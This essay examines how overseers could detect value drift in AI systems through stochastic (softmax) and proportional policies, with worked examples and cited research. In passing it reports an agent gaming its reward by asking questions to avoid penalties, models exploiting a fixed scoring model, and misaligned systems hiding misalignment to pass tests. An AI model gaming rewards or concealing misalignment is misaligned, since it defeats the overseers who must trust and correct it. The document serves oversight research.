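# Stochastic and proportional policies as a way to see an AI's values drift

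## Why an AI's choices can stay the same while its values change

Value drift is a change in what an AI system favours after its developers have trained it or its overseers have approved it. Overseers mostly judge a system by its actions, which can be a poor guide to drift. A system that always takes the option it ranks highest will keep choosing the same one as long as it stays on top, however small its lead becomes. Stochastic and proportional policies turn preferences into actions differently, and they interest safety researchers because behaviour under them can shift gradually as the preferences shift.

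A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or into a probability for each of several actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Suppose a system gives each option a number, and a higher number means it favours the option more. Here, "favour" and "prefer" refer to these numbers and the resulting choices, not to feelings. With two options, the preference gap, written d, is the first option's number minus the second's, so it is negative when the system favours the second.

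A best-option policy always takes the action that the system ranks highest, so it depends only on the sign of the gap. A stochastic policy picks its action at random, with stated odds. If the odds follow the gap, the choice is nearly certain when the gap is wide and close to even when it is narrow. The choice probability, p, is the chance that the policy takes a given action in a given situation. A proportional policy doesn't need chance, because it varies the strength of the action. A stronger preference leads to a larger amount, more effort or a bigger share. A heating system that is either on or off follows a best-option policy, while one that opens its valve further as the room gets colder follows a proportional policy.

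### An assistant that asks or acts

Imagine an assistant that makes 200 decisions a day. Each time it either asks a person or acts alone. Let d be the value it places on acting alone minus the value it places on asking. On day 0, when its overseers approve it, d is -2, so it clearly favours asking. The gap then rises by 0.02 a day:

d(t) = -2 + 0.02t

It reaches zero on day 100. Under a best-option policy, with the tie on day 100 going to acting alone, the record looks like this:

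| Day | Preference gap for acting alone | Decisions taken alone, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.98 | 0 |
| 50 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 99 | -0.02 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 200 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 200 |

From day 1 to day 99, the assistant makes 19,800 decisions and asks every time. By day 99 the gap d has shrunk by 99%, yet no entry in the log is unusual. Even ten times as many decisions would not have revealed the change, because each choice shows only whether d is above or below zero.

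The figures are invented, but working agents do face this choice at about this rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts from its coding agent require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The product's settings trigger those prompts, and since August 2026 Anthropic has been replacing them by default with an automated check. The questions that the agent raises itself are a closer parallel. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that 11% of the stops it initiates are requests for approval before an action.

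### Why the best option changes all at once

The value of asking stays at 0 here, while the value of acting alone climbs gradually from -2 through 0. The value of the best available option also changes gradually, staying at 0 until day 100 and then rising by 0.02 a day. But the best option itself switches from asking to acting alone all at once, because there is no halfway point between them. On day 101 the assistant values acting alone only 0.02 more than asking, which is close to indifference. Yet that small change switches all 200 decisions, after the far larger movement of the previous 99 days changed none.

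*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024), a study of how a system can apply what it has learned to new tasks, includes a small example of how the best policy responds when the reward changes. An agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid at a fixed speed, and its reward at horizontal position x is c times x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. A small change in c therefore leaves the best policy the same unless c crosses zero, in which case the best direction reverses.

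An agent's preference can change smoothly while its choice stays the same. Suppose the agent starts at x = 0 on a grid too wide for it to meet a wall, moves one square per step, and counts each step's reward 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Going right forever is then worth c × (0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 3 + ...) = 90c, and going left forever is worth -90c. The gap between them, 180c, measures how strongly the agent prefers going right. As c falls from 0.01 to -0.01, the gap falls in proportion from 1.8 to -1.8, but the agent keeps going right until c passes zero, then goes left. Ingebrand and colleagues state that, in general, a fixed policy's value changes linearly with the reward, but the best policy does not stay fixed.

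A sudden change in an agent's choices can come from the world as easily as from its values, so inferring values from behaviour can mislead. In the companion example, a treadmill blocks the way to a room with a reward of 10, and an agent too slow to cross it can reach only a reward of 1. If the treadmill runs slightly faster than the agent can, the best route switches at once, even though the agent's rewards have not changed.

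The flip in the running example is also more sudden than it would usually be, because all 200 decisions have the same gap. Suppose instead that the gaps on day 0 are spread evenly between -3 and -1, and that all of them rise by 0.02 a day. The first decisions then switch around day 50 and the last around day 150, with two more switching each day in between. This variety gives overseers some warning, because they would see a gradual trend even under a plain best-option policy with no randomness added. The case for changing the policy is strongest when the decisions are all alike, or when the decision that matters is rare and grave and few similar but less serious decisions would switch before it.

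A stochastic policy removes the jump in each kind of decision, because the odds of choosing an option can change gradually, while the best option can only switch from one to another. If p varies continuously with d, p can jump only when d does. The assistant would act alone occasionally from the start, and more often as the gap closed. On day 100, under a rule that treats the options evenly, it would act alone in about half of its decisions. Under a proportional policy, it might complete a growing share of each job before checking with anyone.

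### How values might move after approval

An AI's values can change only if something in the system can change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a deployed system's output as a draw from a distribution that depends on the input and on an internal state. That state may include earlier exchanges, stored memories and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). In a frozen system the state never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs. Many current products are no longer frozen, because learning within a session and memory between sessions are widely used. Methods that let a deployed system change its own weights are still mostly at the research stage.

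Changes in memory alone could alter how strongly an agent prefers one option over another. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how the strength of a stored preference may drift when an agent repeatedly condenses its notes and loses detail each time. A note that a user insists on approving every payment might weaken over several rounds into a note that the user likes to hear about payments, even though no single round reverses the instruction.

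Frequent retraining is another route, which the software company Cursor already uses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours, after testing each version. At one point the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. This reverses the running example, since the agent moved from acting towards asking. The team noticed the change by monitoring how often the agent made edits, and then altered the reward. The case shows that tracking how often a system does something can reveal a change in a commercial product, although it is hard to tell from the edit rate whether the agent had come to value asking or had found a way round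 the scoring.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez describes a slower and less visible process. Barez imagines a coding assistant that refuses certain requests. Some users object that they are security professionals with a legitimate need, and many of them are. If the assistant updates its weights on whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually honest, and its threshold for refusing shifts over thousands of exchanges. This can happen without an attack, and without any single update being a mistake that a reviewer would have caught. This is a hypothesis about a kind of system that hardly exists yet, and Barez thinks continual learning at scale in frontier models is some way off.

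In a November 2025 post, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose a more general idea, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They hypothesize that a system that starts out aligned, meaning that its aims match what its developers specified, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. This would happen even if the developers selected each modification for its score on alignment tests, as long as the tests are fallible and stay the same.

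The argument borrows from thermodynamics. An aligned system is in an unusual configuration, like a warm pot in a cold room, and haphazard changes to its weights or memory are likely to move it towards a more ordinary one. Selection by tests counteracts this drift, as a burner counteracts cooling, but developers correct only the changes that their tests detect, and the rest accumulate. A version of this problem occurs when engineers train a language model for too long against one fixed scoring model, and the language model learns to exploit errors in the score.

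The same post raises the serious objection that a misaligned system must hide its misalignment to survive the tests, which is also an unusual configuration. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why drift would be more likely in one direction than in the other. One possible reason is that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but Clymer and colleagues knew of no test of that claim. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the fast drifters first. This suggests that drift could be slow even if the hypothesis is right, though the pace depended heavily on how many slow drifters the starting population contained. In a small experiment with real models, LLaMA-70B barely drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell again. Clymer and colleagues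 conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents and guess that it will prove either inaccurate or harmless, though they leave it open for more powerful systems.

Researchers have measured a related phenomenon, goal drift, in existing agents. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) both report cases of it. Value drift can start before any such deviation. The assistant in the running example keeps asking until day 100, although what it favours has been changing since day 1.

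An AI's values might also change suddenly. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues consider agents that reflect on conflicting goals and resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. In the third post of that series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they add that agents with a shared memory could pass such conclusions to one another. If the gap between the values of two options went from -2 to 1 in an afternoon, no policy would show a gradual trend. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about forecasting a learning system's behaviour. Forecasts assume that small differences in the system's state or inputs produce small differences in behaviour, which is not true of chaotic systems. Stochastic and proportional policies can reveal slow drift before it changes which option is best, but they are of little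 use against a sudden change.

### What a useful readout must do

A readout is an observable quantity that overseers use to infer the preference gap. In the running example, the obvious readout is the share of each day's decisions in which the assistant acts alone. To be useful, a readout must change with the preference, change early enough for someone to act, and prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden of reading it.

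The share moves with the preference if it rises when d rises and stays the same when d does. Under a best-option policy the share fails this test, because it is zero for every negative value of d. It can also fail by changing for other reasons, for example when the assistant's workload shifts towards routine jobs that anyone would do without asking. A readout that is reliable at first can become unreliable if developers train against it. In a four-parameter model that Clymer and colleagues built, each correction prompted by a misalignment detector also made the detector slightly less reliable, until it could indicate full alignment in an AI model that was half misaligned.

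The lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment when the best option would have changed. If the overseers need ten days to confirm a problem and restore an earlier version, the alarm has to come by day 90, when d is still -0.2. The best-option assistant gives its first sign on day 100, so its lead time is zero. *Measuring What Persists* (2026), a study of agents that lose their specified character over long sessions, also considers early sensitivity. Its ideal leading indicator is one that has a mathematical basis, that overseers can compute from outputs alone, that detects drift qualitative assessment misses, and that describes what is drifting. The list understandably leaves out the downsides of producing the signal, since the agent would have produced the text anyway, whereas a stochastic policy produces its signal by taking actions.

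The drawback is the harm those actions do. A bad draw is an unwanted action that the system takes because the random choice fell on it. If the assistant acts alone in an average of 5% of its decisions before day 100, it makes ten bad draws a day, or 990 by the end of day 99. A best-option assistant makes none, then acts alone 200 times on day 100. If the overseers notice and stop it that evening, and if every unapproved action does equal harm, the bad draws have done nearly five times as much harm as an early warning could have prevented. If the flip goes unnoticed for five days, the two assistants do about the same harm. If it goes unnoticed for longer, the warning prevents more harm than the bad draws cause, provided that it would have led someone to intervene. The bad draws occur whether or not the values ever drift, so the less likely drift is, the more harm an early warning has to prevent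 to justify them.

Overseers' attention is also limited. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already answered fifty or more prompts. People who miss a glaring request are unlikely to notice that requests have become slightly rarer, so a machine has to count the requests.

Getting an early warning means accepting some bad choices. For the share of solo actions to move well before day 100, the assistant must sometimes act alone while it still favours asking, and each time it does so, it picks the worse option. A rule that almost never acts alone at a gap of -2 makes few of these bad choices, but it also gives the overseers very few solo actions to count.

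## Rules that make choice probabilities follow preferences

Softmax is the best-known rule for making the probability of a choice depend on the strength of a preference. It has one adjustable number, the temperature T. In the running example, T determines how often the assistant acts alone while it still prefers asking, and how early that share starts to rise.

### Deriving the softmax rule

Softmax is the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose a system gives option i the value q_i and takes it with probability p_i. The expected value of its choice is the sum of every p_i × q_i, and a policy that maximised this sum alone would always take the best option. The designer therefore adds a second term, entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

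H = -(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + ...)

The logarithms are natural ones. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. The designer looks for the probabilities that maximise

expected value + T × H

so T is the amount of expected value worth giving up for one more unit of entropy.

Raising p_i slightly changes this total at the rate q_i - T(log p_i + 1). The probabilities must add up to 1, so one option can gain only what another loses. At the maximum the rate is the same for every option, because otherwise moving some probability towards the option with the higher rate would increase the total. It follows that q_i - T log p_i is the same number for every option, and solving for p_i gives the softmax rule:

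p_i = exp(q_i/T) / (exp(q_1/T) + exp(q_2/T) + ...)

With two options, only the preference gap d matters:

p = 1/(1 + exp(-d/T))

Equivalently, log(p/(1-p)) = d/T, so under softmax the log-odds of the first option are proportional to the gap d. The slope of p with respect to d is p(1-p)/T. It is steepest at d = 0, where it equals 1/(4T).

The table shows p, the chance of acting alone in the running example, at two temperatures. It runs to day 200, past the point where the gap reaches zero.

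| Preference gap | Day | p at T = 1 | Solo actions a day | p at T = 0.25 | Solo actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2.0 | 0 | 11.9% | 24 | 0.03% | 0.07 |
| -1.5 | 25 | 18.2% | 36 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| -1.0 | 50 | 26.9% | 54 | 1.8% | 4 |
| -0.5 | 75 | 37.8% | 76 | 11.9% | 24 |
| 0.0 | 100 | 50.0% | 100 | 50.0% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 62.2% | 124 | 88.1% | 176 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 73.1% | 146 | 98.2% | 196 |
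| 1.5 | 175 | 81.8% | 164 | 99.8% | 200 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 88.1% | 176 | 99.97% | 200 |

At T = 1, the daily count of solo actions more than doubles by day 50, but the assistant makes 24 bad draws a day from the start. At T = 0.25, it starts with about one solo action every 15 days, and most of the rise comes after day 75. The limit on the slope also limits how fast the count can change. If the gap rises by 0.02 a day, the count can rise by at most one a day at T = 1 and four a day at T = 0.25.

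In tasks with many steps, the builder also has to decide where the entropy term applies. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) sets out the usual formulation, which adds an entropy bonus at every step, so the value of a situation includes the bonuses still to come. If a situation offers two options each worth q, the situation is worth q + T log 2, or about 0.69T more than either option. An agent trained this way values having options open to it, so part of the gap in value between two options can reflect the bonus. A builder can avoid this by computing the values without any bonus and applying softmax only when the agent acts, although those values ignore the random choices the agent will make later.

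### Why randomness alone is not enough

Under a simpler rule, the assistant takes the option it prefers nine times out of ten and otherwise picks between the two at random. Reinforcement learning researchers call this epsilon-greedy and use it to make a learning system try actions it would otherwise neglect. The assistant acts alone in 5% of its decisions while it favours asking, and in 95% once the gap reaches zero. It takes 10 solo actions a day up to day 99 and 190 on day 100. The solo actions before the switch give no warning, because their rate is 5% whether the gap is -2 or -0.02.

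For choice frequencies to show drift, the odds must depend on how large the gap in value between options is, not just on which one is valued more. Quantilizers also choose by rank. They draw at random from the top-ranked share of a set of actions, so a small change in value can move an action into or out of the draw.

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the jump is a general feature of optimal policies. Xu starts with a reward function under which two actions tie for best in some situation, raises the value of the second action by a tiny amount ε, and works backwards to a reward function that would produce the altered values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most ε(1 + γ), where γ, the discount factor, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. However small ε is, the second action is now the only best one, so a policy that had been taking the first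 must switch completely to remain optimal.

Mixing evenly over the tied actions doesn't prevent jumps in the choice probabilities. With two tied actions, each has a probability of 50%, and the second jumps to 100% as soon as its value is higher. With m tied actions, the jump is (m-1)/m, which is at least a half. The values themselves change smoothly, and no optimal value moves by more than 1/(1-γ) times the largest change in the rewards.

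Adding entropy to the objective removes the jump. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any action changes by at most

δ / (2T(1-γ))

For a single choice with no later steps, γ is zero and this agrees with the slope of softmax. One reward can rise by δ while the other falls by δ, so the gap between them can change by up to 2δ. The slope is at most 1/(4T), so the choice probability changes by at most δ/(2T).

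The bound is much looser over long horizons. At T = 0.25 and γ = 0.99 it is 200δ, so the proof doesn't rule out a probability moving from 0 to 1 when the rewards change by 0.005. The true change may be far smaller. But a continuous rule can still be steep, so a builder who wants a gradual trend has to choose T with the agent's horizon in mind.

Xu also describes the drawbacks of this smoothness. The policy gives up some reward by not always taking the best action, and its outputs can become less decisive. If the reward model penalises a flawed action too little, so that its value is close to the best action's, the policy will take the flawed action fairly often. Xu's example is a language model that sometimes fabricates content.

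The theory describes a policy fully optimised for its reward, but real training is noisy and stops early. In one experiment, Xu trained a large multimodal model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing the safety model shifted scores on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Both results fit the theory, but Xu acknowledges that training noise can also make two runs differ. Neither comparison varied the amount of entropy, so the case for entropy as the remedy rests on the proof.

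### What frequencies reveal about values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's rewards from its behaviour. A system that always picks its best option reveals little about those rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that even a reward function that is the same for every action would fit its behaviour, because every choice would then be optimal.

Overseers can learn much more from softmax behaviour, because they can convert the log-odds back into a gap. If the assistant acts alone in 24 of 200 decisions, p is 0.12 and the log-odds are about -2, so the estimated gap at T = 1 is also about -2. If the count later rises to 54, the estimate becomes about -1. The assistant still prefers to ask, but the overseers can see that this preference has halved.

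The gap isn't the same thing as the reward, though. It combines the immediate reward of an action with the value of where the action leads. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a given softmax policy, an observer can assign any value v(s) to each situation s and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour exactly:

reward(s, a) = T log p(a|s) + v(s) - γ × (expected v of the next situation)

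With n situations and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so they supply only n(k-1) independent numbers, n too few to determine all the rewards.

When the gap rises from -2 to -1, the assistant may have come to value acting alone for its own sake. Or it may have learned that asking tends to cause long delays, without any change in what it ultimately values. The frequencies are the same in both cases. An alarm based on them can still warn that the best option is about to change, but the overseers need other evidence to find out why.

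Observing the same system in a second setting can distinguish between the two explanations. Cao and colleagues show that observing a system under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, is enough to determine its rewards up to a constant. Overseers could do this by running one version of an AI system in two test environments. They would have to assume that its rewards are the same in both and that they know T.

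*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a check a computer can run. The check stacks the transition probability tables for every action in the two environments, weighted by the discount factors, into one matrix. The rewards can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the rank of that matrix, the number of its linearly independent columns, is 2n - 1.

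They also prove that no number of observed systems would be enough when part of the environment changes independently of what the agent does. Suppose an agent's reward is higher on days when electricity is cheap, and it can't affect the price. The agent gets the bonus whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't change how often it makes each choice. This hidden value would start to affect its choices if the agent later gained some influence over the price.

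*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one reward function from all those that fit the observed behaviour, and bounds the error in estimating it from a limited record. Overseers could compare this reward function from month to month as long as the environment stays the same, though it may not be the reward that actually drives the system.

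A noisy chooser can reveal more about its preferences than a perfect one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove this in *Human irrationality* with a choice between two actions, one worth nothing and the other worth θ, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum. A perfect chooser always takes the second action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about θ. A softmax chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(-θ/T)), which is different for every θ, so anyone who knows that probability exactly also knows θ.

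The proof assumes exact probabilities, but overseers only have counts. At T = 1, the worthless action is chosen about 1.2 times in 10,000 if θ is 9 and about 0.5 times if θ is 10, so an overseer would need a very long record to tell the two apart. In practice, choice frequencies are informative about narrow gaps in value but provide almost no information about wide ones.

Chan and colleagues also simulated choosers in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They tried eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, including softmax noise, short-sightedness and optimism. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight, each at its best setting, revealed more about the reward than perfect choice did.

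The gain came from behaviour that varied with the reward, and randomness was not essential to it. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead made much the same manoeuvre under all four candidate rewards, so watching it provided almost no information about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead overtook under some rewards and merged under others, and watching it provided about half of the information needed to tell the four apart.

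These gains depend on knowing how the chooser departs from perfect choice. When the simulated observer used a softmax noise model for a chooser that was systematically biased, the inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Using the right kind of departure in the model, even with the wrong settings, often avoided most of the damage.

Overseers who specify the policy themselves know which formula to use, provided that the system follows the rule. If they wrongly applied the softmax formula at T = 1 to the epsilon-greedy assistant, its steady 5% would give an estimated gap of -2.9 every day until day 99, whatever the true gap was.

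### Other rules, and why human choice varies

Entropy is only one possible reward for spreading probability. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2013), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a whole family of rules, in which the chooser maximises expected utility minus a cost c(p) for each option's probability. The cost must curve upwards, so that concentrating the probability on one option becomes steadily more expensive. With two options, the best probability satisfies

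d = c'(p) - c'(1-p)

where c' is the slope of the cost. The cost T × p log p gives softmax. Economists have also used a logarithmic cost, -k log p, and a quadratic one, k × p². The next table compares the three rules after scaling them to have the same slope at d = 0, which means T = 1 for softmax, k = 0.5 for the logarithmic cost and k = 1 for the quadratic cost.

| Preference gap | Softmax | Logarithmic cost | Quadratic cost |
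|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| -2 | 11.9% | 19.1% | 0% |
| -1 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 25.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The rules give similar probabilities near indifference but very different ones at wide gaps. Under the quadratic cost, p rises linearly from 0 at a gap of -2 to 1 at a gap of 2, and is exactly 0 or 1 outside that range. An assistant with this rule would make no bad draws at a gap of -4 and would give no sign of drift until the gap reached -2. Under the logarithmic cost, it would act alone in 11% of decisions even at -4. Softmax is a compromise between the two. A designer who knows the gap at which the warning should begin can therefore choose a suitable cost.

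Under softmax, unlike the other two rules, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. This means that the number of options affects the readout. Suppose the assistant has one way of acting alone, at a gap of -2 and T = 1, and takes it 12% of the time. If a software update gives it three equally good ways of acting alone, the total rises to 29%, although it values none of them more than before. Overseers can avoid this false alarm by tracking the ratio between asking and one particular way of acting, which has not changed, or by having the system choose first between asking and acting and only then how to act.

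Fudenberg and colleagues also prove how far choices can identify such a rule. Multiplying all the utilities and the cost by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. For softmax, choice frequencies therefore determine d/T but not d and T separately. A move towards even odds might mean that the preference has weakened or that someone has raised the temperature, so T has to be fixed and recorded.

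People often choose differently when they face the same options again. One explanation is that they evaluate options imprecisely, so they are less consistent when the options are close in value. If this is right, how often a person chooses one option over another indicates how strongly they prefer it.

The other explanation is that people mix on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2012) models a person who chooses between lotteries and picks whichever mixture gives the best overall distribution of prizes. Two lotteries may then be attractive only in combination, because each hedges against the other. Removing one may make the person less likely to choose the other. This violates regularity, the condition that removing an option never makes the remaining options less likely to be chosen.

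If an AI system hedged like this, how often it chose each option would be a poor guide to how much it valued that option. For example, an assistant that divided its orders between two suppliers to avoid depending on either might keep a 60:40 split even as its opinion of both changed.

The main evidence for deliberate mixing came from an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva published in 2017. Many participants changed their answers even when they knew they were getting the same question three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that differences in expected utility barely predicted which choices varied.

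In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) attribute that second finding to the experiment's design. The lotteries in each pair were either very close or very far apart in value, and the analysis included a separate variable for whether a pair was hard or easy. That variable absorbed nearly all the effect of the utility differences.

They then ran three experiments of their own. In the first, they estimated each person's utilities from 20 pairs of lotteries. Those utilities predicted inconsistency in 37 other pairs, where choices were less consistent near indifference. The participants could also choose an explicit mixture at no cost. If people were inconsistent because they were mixing on purpose, the mixtures they chose openly should have matched the proportions in their repeated choices, but they did not.

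In the second experiment, halving all the prizes brought the options closer in value, and people chose to toss a coin more often. In the third, the coin toss sometimes cost money. When it did, people chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never paid for it.

People sometimes randomise on purpose when offered a way to do it, especially when they are nearly indifferent, but this doesn't account for most of their inconsistency. The evidence favours strength of preference as the main explanation, at least for choices between lotteries.

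For someone designing an AI policy, the form of the mixing matters more than whether it is deliberate. A softmax policy also mixes on purpose in a sense, since entropy is part of its objective. But its entropy bonus does not depend on what the options are, so it does not favor pairing one option with another as a hedge. All the rules that Fudenberg and colleagues study satisfy regularity and always give the better of two options the higher probability.

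### Building such a policy in a language model

A language model already chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by softmax, which turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. But the scores of a newly trained model mostly reflect which text is likely, and whether they come to reflect preferences between actions depends on later training. Researchers who fit utility models to language models' answers also have to ask whether those answers reflect preferences.

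A common method of training on human preferences begins with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. It usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response is 1/(1 + exp(-d)), where d is the difference in reward. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the reward model should learn a gap of 0.41. Developers then train the language model to maximise reward minus β times its divergence from the original model, an objective that Xu describes as the most common kind of regularisation in practice. For two responses, the solution is

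log-odds of A = log-odds of A in the original model + d/β

If the original model was evenly split and β is 0.1, the log-odds are 4.1 and the trained model gives response A 98% of the time, although the preference for A is only 60:40. If the original model gave A only 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 37% of the time, although most people prefer it. The odds therefore depend on the original model's probabilities as well as on the gap.

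Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), used the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of minority preferences. Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty for moving away from the original model with an entropy term. When that term has a weight of 1, the solution is softmax at T = 1, so a 60:40 preference produces answers in a 60:40 ratio. Later methods such as FlowRL (2025) also train a model to match a distribution based on rewards instead of seeking only the highest reward.

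These methods were not designed to reveal drift, but their target is close to what a drift monitor needs. The important difference is that their entropy term applies to the model's text rather than its decision. A model can word a request for approval in hundreds of ways, so its text can have high entropy even if it always decides to ask. A builder who wants a stochastic decision has to apply the entropy term to the decision, for example by having the model choose between "ask" and "act" in a separate field before it writes anything else.

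Reinforcement learning tends to remove this randomness as training goes on, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that entropy dropped sharply early in training without countermeasures.

A two-option policy shows how this happens. Let z be the log-odds of the better option, which training can adjust. If the objective is expected reward plus T times entropy, it increases with z at the rate

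p(1-p) × (d - Tz)

When T is above zero, z converges to d/T during training, which gives the softmax rule again. When T is zero, z keeps growing as long as d is positive, so p approaches 1 however small the preference is.

The resulting odds also carry little information about the gap. If z starts at zero and follows this rate exactly for a time t, it satisfies exp(z) - exp(-z) + 2z = d × t, so after long training z is roughly log(d × t). Doubling the gap then has the same effect as doubling the training time. At t = 1,000, a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 99.8% and a gap of 1 gives 99.9%. Sampling from this model at a higher temperature would make its choices more varied but would not restore the information about the gap.

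A collapsed policy also responds slowly if the system keeps learning. The factor p(1-p) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so a change in the reward moves the log-odds about 250 times more slowly. The actions could therefore lag far behind the rewards and give a late warning of drift. Developers who retrain a deployed agent every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to keep the entropy term in every update, not only the first.

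Language models are unreliable at making random choices, which is a problem for the seemingly easier approach of telling a model to act alone 12% of the time and letting it make the random draw itself. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several models to produce coin flips and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 reproduced, and often exaggerated, the biases people show when they try to be random.

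If an assistant aiming for 12% acted alone 20% of the time, overseers would estimate its gap as -1.4 instead of -2. They could still see a trend if this bias were constant, but a bias that varied with the prompt's wording or between model versions would look like drift even when the preferences had not changed.

The bias disappears if the model supplies only the values or the odds, and ordinary software makes the draw with a random number generator. The software can record the odds and the random number for each decision, so overseers can check afterwards that every action followed from the draw. They still have to establish that the model supplied the values it would otherwise have acted on.

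## Scaling how strongly to act instead of choosing at random

Under a proportional policy, overseers infer the system's preference from how much it does. This works only if the best amount of action changes gradually with the preference. Whether it does depends on how the benefits and drawbacks of acting grow with the amount.

### When the best amount changes gradually

Suppose the assistant in the running example has a budget for each job. It can commit a share x of the money alone and leave the rest for a person to approve. Let d be the value it places on committing the whole budget alone instead of leaving it all for approval, not counting any extra cost of large commitments. If that extra cost grows with the square of the share, the assistant maximises

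dx - (c/2)x²

where c sets how steeply the cost rises. A slightly larger share adds value at the rate d and cost at the rate cx. The best share is where the two rates are equal:

x = d/c

With c = 4, the assistant commits 25% of the budget when the gap is 1 and 50% when the gap is 2.

A squared cost is often realistic. The assistant may make the most useful purchases first, so that each further purchase adds less, or it may dislike risk. The variance of the outcome grows with the square of the amount at stake, so an assistant that dislikes variance commits less when purchases seem riskier, even if it favours acting alone as much as before. Overseers can infer only d/c from the share, just as they can infer only d/T from softmax frequencies, so they also need to know c to work out d.

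Without the squared cost, the assistant maximises dx. The best share is 100% if d is positive, because every extra bit of budget adds value, and zero if d is negative. Economists call a best choice at the edge of the allowed range a corner solution. Although the assistant can commit any share, it jumps from zero to 100% when d passes zero, as a best-option policy would. Adding a charge of kx only moves the jump to d = k, because the assistant then maximises (d - k)x.

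The squared cost doesn't remove every corner either. A share can't be negative, so an assistant that starts at d = -2 commits nothing until day 100, and the lead time is zero. Its share then grows by half a percentage point a day, which at least gives overseers a chance to notice while the amounts are small. To get a warning before day 100, the designer has to make the assistant commit something even while it favours asking. One way is to base the cost on how far the share is from an even split:

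dx - (c/2)(x - 1/2)², which gives x = 1/2 + d/c

The table compares the three versions as d rises by 0.02 a day.

| Day | Preference gap | No squared cost | Squared cost from zero, c = 4 | Squared cost from an even split, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2.00 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 50 | -1.00 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 99 | -0.02 | 0% | 0% | 49.6% |
| 110 | 0.20 | 100% | 5% | 54% |
| 150 | 1.00 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
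| 200 | 2.00 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The drawback of the early warning in the last column is that the assistant already commits 10% of the money without approval on day 0, close to the 12% of decisions that the softmax assistant takes alone at T = 1. The formula is the same as for the quadratic cost that Fudenberg and colleagues study, except that it gives a share instead of a probability.

Control engineers call a policy that uses only the most extreme actions "bang-bang". *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) shows that a penalty for acting has the same effect in systems that act continuously over time. With no penalty, the best action is at one limit or the other, except in special cases. With a penalty proportional to the size of the action, the best policy switches between full force in one direction, full force in the other, and no action. A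 squared penalty generally makes intermediate actions best.

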